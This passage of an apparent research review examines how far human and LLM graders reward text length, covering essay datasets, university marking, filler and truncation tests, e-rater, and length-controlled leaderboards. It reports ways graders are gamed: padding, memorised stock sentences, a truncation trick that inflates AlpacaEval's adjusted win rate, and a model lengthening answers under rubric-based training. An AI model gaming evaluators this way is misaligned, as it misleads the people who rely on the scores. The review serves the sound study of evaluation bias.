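When people and a machine score the same texts, differences in the writing can't explain why their scores differ, but the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of length. Longer essays often contain better arguments, so a grader who recognises good arguments will tend to give longer essays higher scores even if she ignores length. If people's scores rise faster with length than a machine's do, people may be overvaluing length, or they may be noticing more of the other strengths that longer essays tend to have.

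### One model, three sets of essays

Kucia and colleagues had several LLM graders score three public collections of essays that already had human scores. For the most accurate grader, Llama-3.1-70B, they also measured how closely scores followed word count.

The ASAP 2.0 collection contains persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall score from 1 to 6. DREsS and ELLIPSE consist mainly of essays by people learning English, with separate scores from 1 to 5 for several traits. The DREsS traits are content, organisation and language. The six ELLIPSE traits are cohesion and five aspects of language, such as grammar and vocabulary.

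| | ASAP 2.0 | DREsS | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of essays | 24,728 | 8,487 | 6,482 |
| Average length in words | 363 | 329 | 428 |
| Correlation with length, human scores | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Correlation with length, Llama's scores | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Points per 100 words, human scores | 0.48 | about 0.20 | about 0.06 |
| Points per 100 words, Llama's scores | 0.29 | about 0.17 | about 0.08 |

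The last two rows are slopes, calculated from the correlations and standard deviations that Kucia and colleagues report. On ASAP 2.0, the standard deviation was 148.5 words for length, 1.01 points for the human scores and 0.91 for Llama's when its prompt included the full rubric. The human slope is 0.71 × 1.01 ÷ 148.5, or 0.48 points per 100 words, and Llama's is 0.47 × 0.91 ÷ 148.5, or 0.29. With a shorter prompt, Llama's scores varied less, and its slope would be 0.23. Kucia and colleagues don't state which prompt produced the correlation of 0.47, but human scores rise faster with length in either case. The slopes for DREsS and ELLIPSE are rougher because they use the average standard deviation of the separate trait scores.

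On DREsS, Llama's scores correlate slightly more strongly with length than human scores do, but human scores rise slightly more with each extra word. This can happen because Llama's scores were closer together. Suppose three texts have 100, 200 and 300 words. One grader gives them 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 points, so the correlation with length is a perfect 1, but 100 extra words add only a tenth of a point. Another grader gives them 2, 5 and 4 points, so the correlation is only 0.65, but 100 extra words add a whole point on average.

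A writer paid per point should care about the slope. If only the top 30% get a bonus, the correlation is a better guide, because a tenth of a point can decide the ranking when scores are close together.

### What a weaker correlation shows

Kucia and colleagues suggest that on ASAP 2.0 Llama followed the rubric's content criteria more strictly than human graders did and avoided their tendency to confuse length with quality. A simpler explanation for the figures is that Llama agreed only moderately with human graders in general.

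The reported agreement implies a correlation of about 0.6 between Llama's scores and people's. If Llama's scores were just a noisy version of the human ones, with noise unrelated to length, their correlation with length would be 0.71 × 0.6, or about 0.43, which is close to the actual 0.47. An essay that got one more point from people got only about half a point more from Llama, on average. Llama was less responsive to everything people reward, so its weaker response to length doesn't show that it discounted wordiness.

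By the same reasoning, a noisy copy of the human ELLIPSE scores would have a correlation with length below 0.18, but Llama's was 0.33. Unless noise in the human scores hid most of their link with length, Llama must have rewarded length, or something that goes with it, more than people did. The evidence that Llama gave length more weight than people did on ELLIPSE is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gave length less weight on ASAP 2.0, although the ASAP gap is larger.

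*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) compared six GPT and Llama models with human graders on essays from DREsS and an older ASAP collection. The models tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than people did, and longer essays with minor grammar or spelling mistakes lower. This fits the flatter slopes for Llama on ASAP 2.0 and DREsS.

Strictness about mistakes might be part of the reason, since longer essays have room for more of them. Llama was strict on ELLIPSE, where it scored grammar about a point lower than people did. But its scores there still rose faster with length than people's, so strictness can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation may be that the models gave fewer extreme scores. People tend to give short essays the lowest scores and long ones the highest, so a grader that stays near the middle will score short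 essays higher than people do and long ones lower.

### University essays

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026 by a team led from Cambridge, found that length was more strongly linked to machines' marks than to academics' marks. It used 761 psychology essays by 125 students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. Academics had already marked the essays out of 100 as part of the students' degrees, and the team had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them too.

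The team tried 27 prompts with each model, varying how much of the rubric they included, what they told the model about the usual distribution of marks, and whether they asked for an overall judgment or a separate one on each criterion. They used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, then applied that prompt to all the essays.

The models tended to give longer essays higher marks, a small but statistically significant relationship. The relationship between length and human marks was broadly negligible. Vocabulary range predicted the models' combined marks best, with a small-to-medium effect that came more from Gemini and Claude than from GPT.

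Vocabulary and length are hard to separate, though. One of OpRaise's vocabulary measures divides the number of different words in an essay by the total number of words. This ratio tends to fall as an essay gets longer, because writers reuse common words. An essay with a wide vocabulary for its length may also cover more ideas.

The difference between the academics and the models may be smaller than it sounds. With 761 independent essays, any correlation above about 0.07 would be statistically significant. If the correlation between marks and length were 0.10 for the models and 0.05 for the academics, only the models' would be significant, but the difference of 0.05 could easily be chance. The essays also weren't fully independent, since each student contributed about six.

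Human marks also vary more at random. When the models re-marked 100 of the essays over five days, GPT gave the same mark 84% of the time and the other two at least 98% of the time. Two academics who mark the same essay often agree only moderately, and this variation makes a weak link between essay length and their marks harder to detect.

The models also used a narrower range of marks than the academics. Gemini's marks for the Cambridge essays were only 0.47 times as spread out as the academics' marks, so an extra page would earn more marks from Gemini than from the academics only if Gemini's marks correlated with length more than twice as strongly as the academics' did. Claude's marks at Nottingham were 0.82 times as spread out, so its correlation would need to be only about 1.2 times as large.

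OpRaise covered one subject, and students chose whether to contribute their work. Privacy rules for the essays limited which models the team could use. The three models' marks agreed more with each other than with the academics' marks, so the models may share the same tendencies and shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence.

The team describes the models as oversensitive to features of language, which assumes that the academics gave the right marks. They acknowledge that routine marks aren't a perfect measure of quality. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of such comparisons, makes the same point on the grounds that human graders disagree with one another. If the longer psychology essays were slightly better in ways the academics missed, the models' small reward for length would be fair.

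### When only machines do the grading

Other studies have looked at how machines' scores change with length without estimating the same relationship for people. They also disagree.

In *MMReview*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025) had language models review 240 scientific papers from 17 fields. The models tended to give longer papers higher scores, whether they read the text or saw images of the pages. This pattern didn't match the human reviewers' scores across several ranges of length. Gao and colleagues conclude that models overvalue long papers whatever their quality, but they didn't hold quality fixed. A paper may be longer because it reports more experiments, which is a good reason to score it higher. The mismatch with human reviewers is better evidence of bias, but the study shows it only in broad terms and doesn't estimate how much length raises the scores given by models or humans.

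In *HoWToBench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,302 writing assignments in Chinese, ranging from fiction to contracts, and used GPT-4o to grade the results. Longer texts received lower scores on two of the three tasks.

| Task | Correlation between length and score |
|---|---|
| Filling in missing paragraphs | 0.38 |
| Writing from detailed guidance | −0.18 |
| Writing from a topic and a one-sentence summary | −0.12 |

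The assignments could explain much of the negative correlation between text length and score in guided writing (−0.18). Longer instructions went with longer texts (a correlation of 0.32) and lower scores (−0.44). If instruction length were the only reason text length and score were related, their correlation would be 0.32 × −0.44, or −0.14. Assignments with long instructions may be harder to do well. For the task with a one-sentence summary, the same calculation gives only −0.04 of the −0.12, so something else must matter there.

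Both of these tasks also set an approximate word count. GPT-4o may have given lower scores to texts far over that target because they didn't follow the instructions. The task of filling in missing paragraphs had no target, and longer texts scored higher on it. Feng and colleagues didn't test whether the target caused the difference, for example by giving the same assignments without one.

The results in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) can seem both to support and to contradict a link between length and marks. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six versions then graded all the answers, using an official answer or a rubric where one existed. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, and each grader's typical correlation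 between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74. But Claude's answers scored almost the same as GPT's on average (0.875 of full marks compared with 0.868), although they were 2.3 times as long overall.

Lin's explanation is that length usually reflects completeness. An answer that covers more of what the question asks is both longer and better, but a wordy style alone doesn't raise the mark. This is plausible for exam questions with a clear answer, but the comparison of styles involves only two models. If Claude's answers were slightly less complete than GPT's, a reward for length could have made up the difference, just as extra length hid a deficit in the captions written for ChatGPT. No people graded the answers, so the study can't show whether they would have treated the wordier style differently.

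### How e-rater came to favour length

Evidence that machines give length more weight than people do is older than LLMs. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite research on a US national writing test in which standard versions of ETS's e-rater weighted length even more heavily than human graders did.

This happened even though ETS fitted e-rater to human scores. A likely reason is that the program couldn't measure everything human graders noticed. If graders reward good arguments, and essays with good arguments tend to be longer, a program that can't recognise an argument will predict their scores better by giving some weight to length.

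Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, describes two e-rater measures that made it easy to reward length. "Organisation" depended on the number of parts in an essay, such as the introduction, main points and conclusion, while "development" was the average number of words in each part. Multiplying the number of parts by their average length gives roughly the length of the essay. Perelman reports that ETS researchers found both measures so closely tied to word count that they could use word count instead. An LLM grader not fitted to human scores has no such formula, so e-rater's preference for length is a poor guide to how that grader will treat length.

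When a program and human graders weight length differently, the program's scores can also favour some groups of writers over others. Suppose a program gives 0.2 points more than people do for each extra 100 words, and one group writes 50 words more than another of equal ability. The program will favour the group that writes more by 0.1 points, even if its average score for everyone matches the human average. This is one reason to compare scores by group, as Bridgeman and colleagues did for gender, ethnicity and country.

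The large gap for test takers from mainland China doesn't show only how heavily e-rater weights length, because memorised passages do more than make an essay longer.

### Explanations for the conflict

Different models grade differently. In the university study, vocabulary influenced Gemini and Claude more than GPT, and experiments that pad answers find opposite preferences in different models. These differences could explain why Llama compares differently with human graders than the newer models used by OpRaise do. They can't explain the results of Kucia and colleagues, because the same version of Llama responded to length less than people did on ASAP 2.0 and more than people did on ELLIPSE.

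Across the study's three collections, the correlation between length and score varied more for the human graders than for Llama. It fell from 0.71 to 0.18 for the humans, but only from 0.47 to 0.33 for Llama. Most of the conflict therefore comes from whatever made length matter much more to people in one collection than in another.

The human graders' experience is one possible explanation. Two studies cited by Fleckenstein and colleagues found that experienced graders followed length slightly more closely than novices did. In Fleckenstein and colleagues' own experiment, trainee teachers also gave length less credit than professional raters did. These studies didn't test how experience changes the comparison with a machine. If experience were the explanation, we would also expect the academics who graded the university essays to have followed length closely, but it hardly mattered to them.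 Knowing the subject may matter more than practice at grading, since an expert can judge the content directly, but none of these studies tested that.

Time limits may better explain the human results. Perelman compared several writing tests and found that length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes to write, about 20% when they had an hour, and at most 10% when they had 72 hours. In a 1990 study of psychology essays with no time limit and a maximum of 1,250 words, length accounted for 1.7% of the variance, close to what OpRaise found for human marks in the same subject.

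In a short test, length partly reflects fluency, but students with weeks to write can all fill the space. Perelman's comparison isn't an experiment, though, and the tests differed in their questions, students and graders as well as in time. Students also usually know more about the topic of a coursework essay than about a surprise exam question.

Word limits lower the correlation between length and score even if graders treat length the same way. Suppose people kept awarding 0.48 points per 100 words, as on ASAP 2.0, but a word limit reduced the standard deviation of length from 148.5 words to 50. If nothing else changed, length would account for about 10% of the variance in human scores instead of about 50%. So the very low figure for the 1990 psychology essays may be partly because the essays were similar in length.

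Time and word limits affect the essays themselves, which both people and machines read. These limits can explain why length matters less to human graders in one study than in another, but not why it would affect a machine's scores less than people's on one set of essays and more on another. That reversal would require people to adjust to the situation more than models do. One conjecture is that human examiners treat length as a sign of fluency in a timed test and ignore it in coursework, while a model gives it similar credit in both.

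OpRaise's essays could provide a first test. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the Cambridge essays all came from supervised exams, the Manchester Metropolitan essays were all coursework, and Nottingham's were a mixture. OpRaise reported the effect of length for the three universities together. If the conjecture is right, human marks should follow length more closely at Cambridge than at Manchester Metropolitan, and this difference should be smaller for the models' marks. The students and assignments also differed, so such a result wouldn't prove that timing was the cause.

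The choice between holistic and analytic scoring seems to explain the differences among the three collections, but it doesn't fit the results for university marks or captions. Length mattered most to people on ASAP 2.0, where they gave one overall score, and less on the other two, where they scored traits separately. University marks are usually overall judgments too, yet length hardly affected them. The caption graders scored three separate criteria and still rewarded length more than ChatGPT did.

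Which traits graders score may matter more than whether they score them separately. Extra words can develop an idea but don't improve a writer's grammar. Human scores followed length more closely on DREsS, where two of the three traits are content and organisation, than on ELLIPSE, where nearly all the traits concern language. The primary-school study that Fleckenstein and colleagues review found the same contrast between content and grammar on a single set of texts.

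That study had no machine grader, so it doesn't show whether a model makes the same distinction. Llama's higher correlation on ELLIPSE might mean that its grammar scores reflected a general impression of each essay, including an impression based on length. Researchers could test this by having the same people and the same model score one set of essays twice, once overall and once by trait. If only the model rewarded length in its grammar scores, that would explain the result on ELLIPSE.

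## Tests that lengthen a text without improving it

To test whether graders reward padding, researchers can take a finished answer, add words that contribute nothing, and have a grader score both versions.

Suppose the 100-word answer about the bridge gets 4 marks, and the same answer gets 5 after a researcher adds a restatement of the question and a summary. The writer and the reasons given are the same, so the extra mark must come from the added words, or from chance if the grader is inconsistent. The researcher doesn't have to adjust for the writer's carefulness or anything else a regression might miss.

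It is hard to be sure that added words don't improve a text. A summary can help a hurried reader, and a second explanation may reach someone who didn't follow the first, so a grader who prefers the longer version could be right. Repeating the text exactly is a safer test because it can't add any content, but few writers pad so crudely.

### Repeated paragraphs and lists

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, challenged experts to fool e-rater. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) summarise the study in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*. The 27 participants, who included linguistics professors and specialists in writing tests, read a description of how e-rater worked and then wrote 63 essays. Of the 30 essays they expected to score too high, 26 scored higher with e-rater than with two trained readers, although for six of those 26 the gap was only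 half a point on a 6-point scale. The largest gaps came from repeating whole paragraphs, word for word or with a few changes. ETS later made e-rater flag such essays and send them to human graders. The study didn't measure how many points repetition adds, because nobody scored the same essays without it.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took 23 chatbot answers containing a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information. They then put the reworded list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version to the original for 21 of the 23 answers, but GPT-4 did so for only two. All three declared a tie when they compared two identical answers, so they weren't choosing at random.

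### Filler and missing content

*Judging the Judges* (April 2026) used a filler test and a truncation test on five LLM graders to distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness.

For the filler test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions, on subjects from mathematics to creative writing, and then elaborated on them without adding new facts. This raised their average length from 64 words to 178. Each grader compared the two versions and either chose one or declared a tie. Its score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A grader that chose the longer version 36 times and the shorter one 14 times would score (36 − 14)/50, or +0.44. A score of zero means no overall preference, and +1 means the grader always chose the longer version.

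The truncation test used 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words. A program cut each one at the end of a sentence, which removed real content and left an average of 182 words. The test measured how often the grader chose the full answer over the shortened one.

Four imaginary graders, each with a single simple taste, show why both tests are necessary:

| What the grader likes | Filler test | Truncation test |
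|---|---|---|
| Length | Chooses the longer version | Chooses the full answer |
| Completeness | No preference | Chooses the full answer |
| Brevity | Chooses the shorter version | Chooses the cut answer |
| None of these | No preference | No preference |

The truncation test can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness, because the full answer is also the longer one. The filler test can, but a grader that shows no preference between the padded and unpadded versions might value completeness or might not notice differences between any answers. A grader that chooses the shorter version might penalize filler specifically or long answers in general.

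These are the results when the graders had only a minimal prompt:

| Grader | Filler test | Full answer chosen in truncation test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 22 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 24 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 25 of 25 |

Claude didn't favour padded answers, but it always chose the full answer over the cut one, so it wasn't simply choosing the shorter answer. GPT-4o's results were similar. Both models seem to reward completeness but not length alone.

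The two Gemini models and Llama favored the padded texts, so they could have passed the truncation test just by choosing the longer text. But they chose the longer text more reliably when the shorter one lacked content, even though it was a little under three times as long in both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer text in at most 70% of the filler pairs, compared with all of the truncation pairs, so it probably responds to both length and completeness. However, an answer that stops abruptly may look unfinished even to a grader that can't tell what is missing.

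### How firm the filler results are

With only 50 pairs, some of the filler scores could be due to chance. If there were no ties, Claude's −0.12 would mean that it chose the shorter version 28 times and the longer one 22 times. Fifty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven almost half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's split would be 31 to 19, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time. Llama's split of 36 to 14 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The scores are therefore good evidence that some models tend to choose text with filler, but weak evidence that Claude tends to avoid it.

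Another problem is that 16 of the 50 expanded answers came out shorter than the originals. *Judging the Judges* kept these pairs and counted a choice of the original as a choice of the longer text, even though the original contained no filler. Llama chose the longer text in 22 more pairs than the shorter one. Even if it chose the original in all 16 faulty pairs, it must still have favoured the expanded version in the other 34, by at least six. By the same reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the expanded version by at least four. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall margin was only 12, so it may not have favoured the expanded version at all in those 34 pairs.

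Part of the apparent preference for longer answers could also be a preference for formatting, if expanding the answers gave them more of it. In a separate test, four of the five models strongly preferred text with headings, lists and bold type to plain prose with the same content. Formatting can't explain the whole preference for length, though, because Claude preferred formatted text almost as strongly as the Gemini models did but showed no preference for longer answers.

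The prompt also affects the filler score. When the graders had to score five criteria and reason step by step before choosing, then repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, Claude's filler score rose from −0.12 to +0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28. The criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, and elaboration may look like both. A length weight therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, and an organisation that tests a grader with one prompt and then uses it with another may get a different result.

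The longer prompt may not have made Claude worse. On a different set of answers, it raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58% to 69.5%. Perhaps people would also have liked some of the expanded answers. In *Judging the Judges*, two people checked the formatting pairs and cared much less about layout than most of the models did, but nobody did the same check for length.

### A scoring system that looks for particular skills

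In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested padding on a system that scores each answer separately. The system marks a test of personal and professional skills, in which students read or watch a scenario and write how they would respond. In one scenario, two friends who lead a group project disagree about a strict schedule, and the student must suggest how the two could have worked better with the group.

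Walsh and Ivan selected 545 answers by 318 students, covering the full range of scores from 1 to 5. They lengthened each answer in four ways and had the system score every version.

| Text added to the answer | Average words | Average score | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 3.11 | Does not apply |
| A second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill that the question tests | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
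| A restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | +0.01 |
| A stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 66 | 3.28 | +0.16 |

Naming the skill and restating the scenario made practically no difference to scores. Restating the scenario is the stronger test because it made answers 77% longer, adding 42 words. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from −0.08 to +0.09 points. Even the upper end amounts to less than a quarter of a point per 100 words.

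Copying the whole answer lowered the score. Walsh and Ivan think the repetition made the answers less clear. That is plausible, but the scores weren't very sensitive to presentation in general. When they randomly altered 30% of the characters, which made the text barely legible, scores fell by only 0.11 standard deviations.

The stock sentence, a promise to approach people respectfully and without judging them, raised the score. It is relevant to a test of interpersonal skills, but a student can memorise it and add it to almost any answer, much like the shell language in GRE essays. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.17 to 1.02, a larger drop than after any other addition, which suggests that the sentence helped weak answers most. Students with little to say would therefore gain the most from learning such sentences.

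A system that gave every answer roughly the same score would also resist padding, but this system's scores did depend on content. When Walsh and Ivan paired the original answers with questions about different skills, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69.

The system's design may explain why most of the padding did not raise scores. A GPT-5-series model first identifies behaviour related to the skill in question, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict. A regression fitted to human ratings then weights these features. Restating the scenario adds no new behaviour, so the regression has nothing more to score. Project Essay Grade also used a regression fitted to human judgments, but its inputs included a word count.

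This explanation remains untested, because Walsh and Ivan didn't have the same language model score the answers directly. They cite a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi in which copying the whole text raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale. The scoring system in that study also used a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, so using one doesn't by itself protect against padding. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the skills test, so an independent test of their system would be more convincing.

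Giving the grader a reference answer may also help. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026), LLM graders that compared each answer with a reference generally gave lower scores to answers of 10 to 15 sentences than to answers of three or four. The exception was one small model on one set of questions.

### Longer explanations and human confidence

People can also mistake length for quality when they can't check the content. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be correct. The 179 participants in the experiment on length each saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects or trivia.

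The researchers varied the explanation that came with the answer. The models wrote the long explanations without any instruction about length, with medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. For the short ones, the prompt asked for as few words as possible, and the medians were 24 to 34 words. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was, in about nine words. Each question appeared about equally often with each type of explanation, so the long explanations didn't accompany better answers.

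Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The data fit a difference between long and short explanations 25 times better than no difference (a Bayes factor of 25). For short explanations compared with none, the Bayes factor was over 100.

The long explanations made participants more confident in right and wrong answers alike, so the extra confidence did not help them tell the two apart. The researchers tested this by calculating the probability that a participant gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference small enough to be chance.

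These participants had little chance of judging the content themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. One short explanation in the study justified a correct answer about colliding carts with the false claim that velocity is conserved in collisions, an error that a reader needs some physics to notice.

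The long explanations often gave reasons that the short ones left out, so they weren't strictly padding. An expert might have used those reasons to spot a mistake, but for the people in the study, the extra text had the same effect as padding. It raised their opinion of the answer without helping them judge it. An examiner with a rubric and knowledge of the subject should be harder to mislead, but with two minutes for an essay, they may not be able to use all of that knowledge. The participants were also estimating whether a short answer was right, and people who grade prose may treat length differently. In the experiment with shortened tweets, for example, readers tended to favour slightly shorter versions.

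### How closely the padding resembles real writing

Most of the artificial padding adds much more length than the caption writers did. Captions written for ChatGPT were about 10% longer than those written for a human, whereas the filler in *Judging the Judges* nearly tripled the length of the answers, and copying an answer doubles it. A grader that favours 114 extra words of filler may not respond to four, and one that penalises an obvious copy may still reward a few unnecessary adjectives. The closest match in size is the sentence naming the skill, which added 14% and did not raise the score.

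Heavy padding does occur outside experiments, though. Some authors stuffed Kindle books with old stories, adding far more text than any of these experiments did, and some language-test candidates memorise most of an essay. Tests that paste in text imitate these practices reasonably well. They imitate padding during composition less well, because writers who pad as they compose mix filler with content. They might add a weak example, which has some value, but less than its length suggests.

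Asking for a longer text can add content as well as words. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), language models were told to argue for different answers to a question in 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo judged who won. Debaters with longer arguments got higher ratings, and the researchers concluded that the judge preferred long arguments to shorter, more truthful ones. But a debater with 300 words can also make points that don't fit into 100. This makes the test more realistic than one that adds only filler, but it means that more than length may have changed.

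Paid writers also have a reason to search for padding that works. Walsh and Ivan tried four additions, and one of them raised scores. A student who heard this would use only that one, so the average effect of the four is a poor guide to how much padding could raise a score. The challenge to e-rater came closer to real gaming in this respect, because its participants knew how the program worked and could look for weaknesses.

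None of the recent experiments on LLM graders had people grade the padded texts too, so they can't show whether padding would have influenced human graders less. In the skills test, trained raters had already scored the original answers. If other raters with the same training scored the padded versions without knowing about the changes, the effect of each addition on human and machine scores could be compared directly.

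## Ways to design a grader that length does not mislead

An organisation whose grader rewards padding can limit how much people write, change what the grader looks for, correct the scores afterwards or change the grader itself. Researchers developed most of these remedies to compare AI systems and have tested few of them on people. Any remedy changes what earns marks, so human writers who find out about it may adapt in new ways.

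### Limits on length

The simplest remedy is a maximum length. In the caption experiment, Almog and colleagues allowed up to 400 characters, and the human graders gave about 1 more point out of 9 for every extra 100 characters. If length alone earned those points, a writer who stretched an average caption of 229 characters to the limit would gain 1.7 points. With a limit of 250 characters, the writer would gain only 0.2. A tight limit also discourages padding because padding leaves less room for content. Amazon's cap of 3,000 pages is too loose to have this effect.

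A maximum length may become a target for people with nothing left to say, as it already is for some language-test candidates, and it forces people with more to say to cut something. A minimum length can force people to pad. In the experiment by Almog and colleagues, anyone who fully described a simple photograph in 120 characters had to add 30 more to reach the minimum of 150. The limits stayed the same throughout the experiment, so the results don't show how much a tighter range would have helped.

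*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a study of language models, recommends stating the desired length in the task. Many questions don't make clear whether they call for a sentence or a page, so it is hard to call a grader wrong for preferring the longer answer. If the question asks for about 100 words, a 200-word answer has failed to follow the instructions, and the grader can mark it down.

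### Separate scores for separate criteria

Scoring each criterion separately should limit how much length can distort a grade, but an LLM grader may not keep the scores separate. While testing their prompts, Almog and colleagues asked ChatGPT to grade a caption on all three criteria at once, and ChatGPT sometimes gave several criteria the same grade and justification. They therefore used a separate prompt for each criterion.

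They don't report how often this happened or whether the change reduced the credit for length. Some of that credit remained, since ChatGPT still gave about half a point more per 100 characters. But separate scores make it possible to calculate a length weight for each criterion. A large length weight for accuracy would be suspicious, because a description doesn't become more accurate just by getting longer.

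The wording of the criteria matters too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a language model during training to score well on rubrics. The model's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers tended to meet more of the criteria that required something to be present, such as a particular fact, but length had almost no relationship with meeting criteria that required something to be absent, such as an error.

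This was a correlation, and some of the added text may have been useful, but it suggests that a rubric that lists only things to include will encourage people to write more in the hope that something matches. A criterion such as "contains nothing irrelevant" would discourage this. A rubric that lists only things to avoid would have the opposite problem, because a blank page would satisfy it.

### Adjusting scores with a regression

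A third approach keeps the grader unchanged and adjusts its scores to a common length, as in the comparison of captions at equal length. If better writers also write more, any such adjustment takes away some of the credit they earned for quality.

The best-known early example is AlpacaEval, a test in which AI systems answered 805 instructions and an LLM grader, GPT-4 Turbo, compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline system. A system's win rate was the average probability that the grader preferred its answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) showed how easily length could change this number. The baseline system had a win rate of 50% against itself by definition, but telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

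To correct for this, they fitted a regression for the probability that a system wins a comparison:

probability of winning = logistic(m + φ·tanh(d) + i)

Here m is the system's strength relative to the baseline, and i reflects the instruction's difficulty. d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation, and φ is the length weight. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The tanh function levels off as d grows, so the second thousand extra words count for less than the first.

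Suppose that m is −0.4, φ is 0.8, i is 0 and the system's answer is longer by one standard deviation, so the length difference d is 1. The total is −0.4 + 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.21, which gives a 55% chance of winning. To adjust for length, we set d to 0. The total is then −0.4, which gives a 40% chance of winning, so the system's apparent lead came from its longer answer.

After this adjustment, the detailed and concise versions of the baseline had win rates of 51.6% and 41.9%, much closer together than before. The ranking of systems also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous pairs of AI answers. The rank correlation across 38 systems rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though an improvement this large could be chance (p = 0.07). The votes are an imperfect check because people may like long answers too. The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had favored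 long answers more than the voters did, but it doesn't show that the adjusted scores are free of length bias.

The adjustment also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers, kept those that were clearly better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The system then won when its answers were of normal length and lost when they were very short, so the regression treated the losses as an effect of length and predicted that the system would do well if all its answers were as long as the baseline's. The adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. When the researchers penalized large weights on length in the regression, the adjusted figure fell to 12.2%, still over three times the unadjusted one.

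In an exam with ten questions, a student could properly answer the four she knows and write one line for each of the others. If the examiners adjusted her marks using the relationship between length and marks in her own answers, they might attribute her low marks on the short answers to brevity rather than lack of knowledge. They could avoid this by estimating a single length adjustment from all the students' answers, so that no student has much influence on it.

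### Style control and a common length

Chatbot Arena adopted a similar adjustment for its human votes in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe it in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post published by LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site. They added four features to the regression that ranks the systems: length and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. They divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so an answer of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with one of 20 counts as a difference of 0.33, while 520 compared with 500 counts as only 0.02.

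Length mattered more than any of the formatting. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading systems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may be correlated with real quality. On a reasoning question, for instance, a step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it better. They wanted to run randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

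The site, now called Arena, doesn't apply the adjustment everywhere. In August 2025, it announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the search leaderboard would show unadjusted rankings by default, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A correction that suits one task may therefore not suit another, even among human voters on the same website. In May 2026, Arena used the same regression method to correct two new biases in part of its data, including a preference for the answer on the left. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard from 2025 that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

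Adjusting scores for length sometimes hardly changes them. In *NoeVera*, Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026) compared an AI research assistant with other systems, using two LLM graders to score the answers from 0 to 1. For each system, they estimated how scores changed with the logarithm of length, then calculated what its average score would be at 1,240 words, without cutting or lengthening any answers. The adjustment changed the average scores by less than 0.01 and didn't change the rankings.

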